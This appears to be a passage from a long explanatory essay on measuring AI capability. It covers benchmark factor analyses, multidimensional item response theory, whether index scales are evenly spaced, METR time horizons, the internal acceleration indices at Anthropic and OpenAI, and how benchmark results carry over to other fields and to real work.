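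The three abilities were not independent. Comprehension and reasoning, for instance, had a correlation of 0.51, so a more general ability could underlie both. But models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

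That doesn't mean AI models have more general intelligence than people. The tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. Three of the tests were collections of knowledge questions whose scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. Half of the tests also had more than 500 questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations.

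*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. Within a family of models that differ mainly in size, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

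### Claudiness and other leftovers

Newer data still show a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

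The factor looks weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained only about half the variance. The analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023, among them tests of office work, computer use and video, so the tests may have had less in common. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models.

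The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

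Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on. However, the later group contained only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would typically give around 60%, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The newer models were also close to the maximum score on some of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate. When Krakauer added models one by one to a single sample, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

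Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. Most of this pattern comes from arithmetic and is not evidence of hidden specialisation. The factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative remainders on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and the observed average was −0.24. The two pairs that stayed strongly positive are better evidence of separate abilities. They were competition mathematics with difficult science questions (0.59) and grade-school mathematics with short programming tasks (0.53).

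### Why a common factor need not be one ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate even if no general ability exists. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their correlation will be about 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between people's test scores. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although nothing in the test-takers corresponds to it.

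Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers improve many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world, unless training on one speciality also improves the others.

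Ruan and colleagues found that more computing power raises the general component within a model family. That could be because the models have one general ability, or because more computing power improves hundreds of separate skills together.

The passage of time also creates correlations. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 10 | 30 |
| B (2023) | 20 | 20 |
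| C (2023) | 30 | 10 |
| D (2026) | 70 | 90 |
| E (2026) | 80 | 80 |
| F (2026) | 90 | 70 |

Within each year, models that are better at mathematics are worse at writing (a correlation of −1), but across all six models the correlation is +0.86. Epoch AI warns that sparse data over a long period inflate correlations in this way. Krakauer tested how much this matters by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so time explains part of the common factor but not most of it.

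Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for the number of parameters. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, had two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%.

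Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change of curve therefore seems to have split the factor, and the number of abilities researchers find can depend on a technical choice unrelated to abilities.

The results also depend on the choice of tests and models. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came mainly from four tests of text prediction, so a study without such tests could not have found it. Almost every model in these studies is a language model meant to handle many tasks. If half the sample were chess engines, Go programs and spell checkers, being good at one task would no longer predict being good at another.

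### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and each question a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))

Suppose model A has an ability of 3 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge, and model B has the reverse. Every question has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2.

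| Question | Weight on reasoning | Weight on knowledge | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Quiz | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

On a test with equal numbers of puzzles and quiz questions, two models each score 50%. A formula that gives each model a single ability score would rate them as equal and predict the same result for both on every question.

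Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested how much the extra abilities help. They collected answers from each of 65 models to all 109,564 questions, which came from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three factors. They therefore used a formula with three abilities, including a general one that counts on every question.

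In each of 20 rounds, they used 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions and treated the other ten as new. A program chose questions for each new model one at a time, based on the model's answers so far. In the one-ability version, a question's information about a model is slope² × p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. If two questions have the same slope, one with a 50% chance of success gives about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance, because we learn little when a model answers an easy question correctly.

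The three-ability version needed a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Choosing informative questions that also required little text cut the total needed for this accuracy from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

With 16 questions, the one-ability version did about as well as the three-ability version. With 128, the three-ability version was more accurate on every task, and its average error fell below 6 points. A single ability score therefore gives a good first estimate, and the other abilities become useful once there is enough data to measure them.

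Krumdick and colleagues predicted results only on tasks that other models had already tried. The program had data on how hard all 112 tasks were, because the 55 other models had answered questions from them. Most of the tasks were short, with clear answers, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. A small check with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy.

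### Can people and AI share a scale?

With one ability, the item response formula predicts the same ranking on every test, for any difficulties and any positive slopes. But in real results, people rank below AI models on some tests and above them on others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of four-option science questions, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while a leading model scores about 95%. On ARC-AGI-3, people were far ahead of the best AI systems in March 2026.

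A fair comparison of people and AI systems requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. In item response theory, each question must have the same difficulty and slope for both. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, notes that researchers can check this by estimating these parameters separately for each group. If the estimates differ significantly, equal scores do not show equal ability.

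Haznitrama and colleagues found such a difference in a memory game. Players open boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People scored 98% when they could see a record of their moves, and did worse when they had to remember them. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information. Only 11 people took part, but the contrast is large. Across the study's tasks, roughly the same conditions were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, but this was not true of the other eight models.

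One way to include people is to use more than one scale. In summer 2026, a group of researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities and added nine categories of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- fluid intelligence (abstract and visual puzzles)
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
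- agentic capabilities (long tasks that require a series of actions)
- "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

The best models scored higher than every human category in science but lower than the experts in fluid intelligence. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Broad recall also contributes a lot to the science result, since even an expert knows only part of the field that such a test covers.

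The four-ability version predicted missing scores much better than a one-ability version, but it needed strong assumptions. Only 6% of the table had scores, and without further information, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts were at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that each new model in a series was probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, mainly on agentic tasks. The data show that one scale is too few to describe people and AI together, but not that there are exactly four abilities.

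### When one number is enough

A single number works well for following progress over several years or comparing models that are far apart. Ilić and Gignac's results give a rough idea of how far apart. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if we knew a model's general ability exactly, its score on a particular test would therefore vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

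If a model's predicted score on a test, based on the general factor, is 30 points higher than another's, it will score higher about 96% of the time, assuming that the remaining variation follows a bell curve and is independent for the two models. If the predicted gap is only 2 points, the figure is 55%, close to chance. Someone choosing between two leading models for a particular job should therefore compare their scores on similar work rather than their index values.

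A profile is also necessary for specialised systems. Epoch AI notes that a model can have a low index score and still be very capable in its own field. A general score can also be a poor guide to performance on unusual tasks. In a test of ten models, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between scores on picture puzzles and the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but a developer who needs a model for visual puzzles would be unwise to choose one by its general score.

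## Do equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in capability?

Suppose the best score on an index is 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. Progress seems to have doubled in speed, from 10 points a year to 20. If the scale were spaced differently, so that the middle score was 115, the models would stay in the same order, but both yearly gains would be 15 points and progress would seem steady. If the middle score was 120, progress would seem to slow down. Anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up needs a reason to prefer one spacing to the others.

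### Ranks without distances

A 2026 essay on AI measurement argues that no existing measure gives us reason to think that equal steps in score mean equal gains in capability. Getting from a score to a capability takes two inferences, first from the score to skill at the tested tasks, then from that skill to whatever people care about. A ranking can be right even if both connections are approximate, but the gaps between scores match the gaps in capability only if both are nearly exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

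The essay compares this with IQ testing. Traditional IQ scoring ranks people by their total marks, then spreads the ranks along a bell curve. Someone ahead of 50% of people gets 100, someone ahead of 84% gets 115, and someone ahead of 97.7% gets 130. Both steps are 15 points because the scorers chose a bell curve. In percentiles, they would be 34 and 14 points. IQ can still help predict school results and job performance, because those predictions mostly depend on putting people in the right order.

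School tests that follow children over several years are an even closer parallel, because their designers have to put easy and hard tests on a single scale. The method they choose can determine whether children's learning appears to speed up or slow down with age.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve to relate capability to benchmark scores, and the curve's shape determines how much capability a gain in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. If the index used a straight line instead, the second step would be about two-thirds as large as the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their data about as well as the curve.

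The essay concedes that the choice of curve changes only the details of the index. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. But ranks are a poor measure of how fast models improve. A developer that releases a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one adds a hundred places to the ranking without making more progress.

A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks respond more sharply to small differences between models, steady progress could look like acceleration. The index can correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If the shapes can differ, the data determine only the order of the models.

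### Hours or doublings

The same question arises in a simpler form with time horizons, because one can count progress in hours or in doublings. The table shows two invented trends.

| Year | First trend | Doublings in the year | Second trend | Doublings in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 1 hour | – |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 2 | 16 hours | 2 | 9 hours | 1.2 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 2 | 16 hours | 0.8 |

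The first trend doubles at a steady rate, so it grows exponentially in hours. The second gains 3, 5 and then 7 hours in successive years, so it speeds up when measured in hours but slows down when measured in doublings.

Measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions. The essay gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes (just under 5 hours) and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes (about 12 hours). Measured in hours, that single upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. It is much easier to believe that the upgrade was an advance of about 1.3 doublings.

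The share of METR's tasks that a model completes also rises by roughly six percentage points with each doubling. The essay suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A graduate student in mathematics might answer an exam question in an hour that would take a beginner weeks of study, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If the essay is right, steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours.

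The choice of unit also affects curve fitting. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons in hours and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025. But the method minimised squared errors in hours, so the longest horizons had almost all the influence on the fit. A 10% error in a five-hour horizon is 30 minutes, more than eight times GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes.

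An S-shaped curve rises fastest at half its ceiling. The best horizons in June 2025 were about two hours, so if the fitted curve passed near them, its ceiling was about four hours. Opus 4.6 far exceeded that in the month the paper appeared.

### Does an outside unit help?

One response is to tie the scale to a real quantity, as METR does with the time people take to complete tasks. Hours form a ratio scale and are easy to interpret, but equal increases in time may not mean equal increases in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. A task's length also depends on who does it, so a two-hour task could take a stronger worker one hour and a weaker one four.

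Chess ratings are tied to the odds of winning, so they can be converted into a ratio scale on which twice the strength means twice the odds against any opponent. For a game, that is close to what people mean by ability. But the best engines almost never lose to people, and it would be strange to call them infinitely better at chess. Outside games, the odds of winning match what people mean by ability less closely, since a model that outscores another in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 need not be 999 times as useful to a programmer.

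Money is another possible unit. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

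Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270, so its yearly growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 and then 6.7.

### Does a straight line help?

Another reply is to look for a scale on which many different trends are straight. If two measures built in different ways agree on the spacing, this is some evidence that the spacing isn't arbitrary. The Epoch index and the logarithm of METR's horizon agree roughly, though not exactly:

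| Step | Index points | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

A doubling took fewer points in the first step, perhaps partly because the models were crossing the flat stretch, where horizons grow easily. (Astra's horizon also comes from a different set of tasks.)

The history of measuring temperature gives some hope for this approach. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree varied between early thermometers. Scientists improved their instruments and theories together until they could use thermodynamics to define a scale that did not depend on any one liquid, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability.

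A straight line does not show that the measure is right either. In a LessWrong comment (*dprkay's Shortform*), dprkay (2026) raises the possibility that indices of this kind tend to produce straight lines because benchmark designers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks. Researchers who choose a scale because it makes progress steady also cannot use that scale to show that progress is steady. They could instead set the spacing using one set of models or years and test it on another.

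### Trying several scales

A more practical reply is to check whether a conclusion also holds on other reasonable scales. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the Epoch index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and METR's time horizon had a smaller speedup, of 40%, that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested this further with four measures: the index, the time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. One version of the analysis included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every measure except WeirdML showed an acceleration.

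That is decent evidence, but the three measures may share a distortion. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 on, around the same time as reasoning models. According to the essay, the new tests' slopes in the index average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about twice as much without the penalty that keeps slopes from becoming extreme. METR's tasks are similarly divided. About a quarter are very short software actions from one collection, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another. The horizon begins to rise faster at about the point where models move from the first group to the second.

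Such a join can change a model's time horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single slope to both groups of tasks. Perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely change the doubling time. Those checks all count progress in doublings, so they show that the slope is reliable on that scale but don't test whether each doubling is an equal gain in capability.

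### Anthropic's index after October 2025

The spacing matters most for a claim published in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold tied to progress at twice its earlier rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company seems to have crossed that threshold.

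The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes a table of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on the public index.

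Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of this ratio for the period since October 2025 as 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

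METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than the interval suggests. It says that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

A ratio of slopes does not depend on the scale's zero or unit, so doubling every AECI score, or adding 50 to each, leaves the 1.9 unchanged. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would change it. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which at that ratio implies about 15 a year before. Anthropic's best models gained the earlier and later points on different parts of the scale. If a point above the October 2025 level represented only about half as much capability as a point below it, progress would have been steady.

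Nobody has shown that later points are worth half as much as earlier ones. The difference in slopes between older and newer public benchmarks suggests that a distortion this large is possible, but the distortion would also have to begin at about the right date. Time-horizon measurements cannot yet resolve this question, because METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable with its version 1.1 tasks.

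### A jump, a faster trend or a late arrival

Even if equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in capability, the same scores can support different forecasts. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 29. The yearly rate could have increased to 29, or it could still be 15, with a one-time jump of 14. We would expect another 29 points the next year in the first case, but only 15 in the second.

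Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). Anthropic's unreleased models make that less plausible. Including the recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay refitted the chart with both a jump and a change of slope, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview. These fits use few points with wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the pattern could be noise.

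The ratio also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make those models look better than they are, so 1.4 could be too low.

A comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment suggests large-scale reasoning training as another cause. The speed-up in the public index in 2024 was mostly due to OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from this training later. If so, each company sped up once, for the same reason, and AI coding assistants might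 have had little to do with it.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders cannot fully check these judgments. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That evidence may well support METR's conclusion better than AECI does, but readers cannot use it to decide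 how far to trust AECI's spacing.

Forecasters have already used the estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines a doubled pace with the 80% share to get a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.3 if the overall ratio is 1.4, and 2.4 if it is 3. The forecasters now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

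### OpenAI's internal index

OpenAI published an internal index on 18 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents "OpenAI ECI" as one of three measures of research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. The last two are counts with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that either has doubled, but twice as many lines of code or experiments need not produce twice as much progress.

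OpenAI is also reporting on its own work, while METR is an outside evaluator. The slopes of the two internal indices can't be compared directly, because a point on one may not equal a point on the other. Dividing later growth by earlier growth on each index would remove the difference in units, but comparing the resulting ratios would still require the points within each index to be evenly spaced.

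We can avoid the spacing problem by giving both companies' models the same tests and recording when each company reaches each score. If Anthropic reached 150 six months after OpenAI but reached 165 at the same time as OpenAI, it went from 150 to 165 in six months less than OpenAI did. This would remain true under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. The comparison would show which company was improving faster, but not whether either was improving faster than before.

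## Do the measures hold in other fields and in real work?

Giving two companies' models the same tests shows which did better on them, but people usually want to draw broader conclusions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that posts sharing METR's time-horizon chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart covers software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. To support that conclusion, the measure would also have to hold in other fields, on messier tasks and in everyday use. So far, the pace of improvement has mostly generalized to these settings better than the level of capability has.

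### Other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on existing benchmarks in several fields. Few of these benchmarks included human completion times for every task, so METR used a method that needs less detailed data. It regarded the result for any single benchmark as noisy.

| Field | 50% time horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
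| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | no data by task length | 0.6 doublings a year |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in software might therefore manage only one to two and a half minutes of computer use. This gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software. Part of the gap may come from clumsy tools for reading screens, which developers can improve without a better model. Self-driving is the exception in that its horizon doubles more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

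Horizons can differ even in a field that METR's own tasks partly cover. Lyptus Research tested models on cyberattacks, using seven benchmarks and 291 new tasks that security professionals helped calibrate. According to *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x*, the best models had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take experts a little over three hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the study. Among models released since 2024, the horizon for cyberattacks doubled every 5.7 months, compared with about every three months on METR's tasks.

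*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs. It uses more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 17,000 evaluations from people who do that kind of work. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models from mid-2024 did acceptable work about half the time, and models from the third quarter of 2025 about 65% of the time. In mid-2024, the best models' horizons on METR's software tasks were still well under an hour, so in this case those tasks understated what AI could do elsewhere, perhaps because a report can be good enough despite flaws that would stop a program from running.

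The success rate in that study also fell only slowly as tasks got longer, which makes a time horizon hard to interpret. Raising the success rate from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to the log-odds of success. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, that improvement roughly doubles the horizon. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon more than 70 times as long. In fields where length has little effect on difficulty, the share of tasks completed is a steadier measure than the time horizon.

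### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. METR (2026) asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a person, so its data cannot distinguish between the two.

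METR scored the longer tasks in its collection for messiness, using 16 features that make real work difficult, such as irreversible mistakes or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of similar length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models improved at a similar pace on the tidier and the messier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend does not depend on tidy tasks.

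But none of the tasks had more than eight of the features, and METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The success rate cannot keep falling by eight percentage points per feature that far, because going from three features to ten would lower it by 56 points, which is impossible for a model that starts at 50%.

Scoring can also leave out some of what real work requires. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed the code that had passed, they found that none of it was ready to use, because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. Neither the 38% pass rate nor the count of zero usable solutions shows how much work remained, and that count could stay at zero while the code improved.

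The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR staff considered none of these designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are ordinal, so they show that the models improved, but not by how much, or how much further they must improve before their designs are useful.

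In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on such hard-to-check tasks.

A plausible cause of this weakness is that the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Automatic tests also need answers that a program can check. A collection of such tasks will therefore tend to make AI look better at work in general than it is.

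Judgment is also made up of separate abilities. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis of "experimental research taste" in which AI already exceeds an expert baseline. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, provisionally concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

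### What AI companies see in their own work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published updated estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers actually delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

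| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September claim and these figures can both be true, because researchers also delegate tasks that are not well defined. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

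Agents can also succeed with help, so a 25% success rate without intervention does not mean a 75% failure rate, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats it that way. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the human times in the September report were estimates. An AI classifier read each session in that report and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which makes agents look more successful than they are if they fail more often in those sessions. The November comparison used an updated method, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated.

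That change could greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks that researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. OpenAI saw a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. It also saw researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate, so the net effect is unclear.

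Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

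The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic's refers to all its research work and OpenAI's only to delegated tasks. If a company delegated a tenth of its work to agents and they succeeded 80% of the time, it would score 80% on OpenAI's kind of measure, but the agents would have completed only 8% of its work.

The calculation below converts OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons. It assumes that every task in a group has the same length, the group's geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and draws METR's curve through the two points.

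| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. How fast progress appears therefore depends on which horizon is reported.

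### Naam's argument

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data of this kind contradict the forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compares benchmark and real-work horizons at 80% success, estimating METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and taking the real-work data from OpenAI's report and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For matched models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

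A second comparison uses the best benchmark-based horizon for 1 September, 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gave a similar 16 minutes. The factors of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models on both sides.

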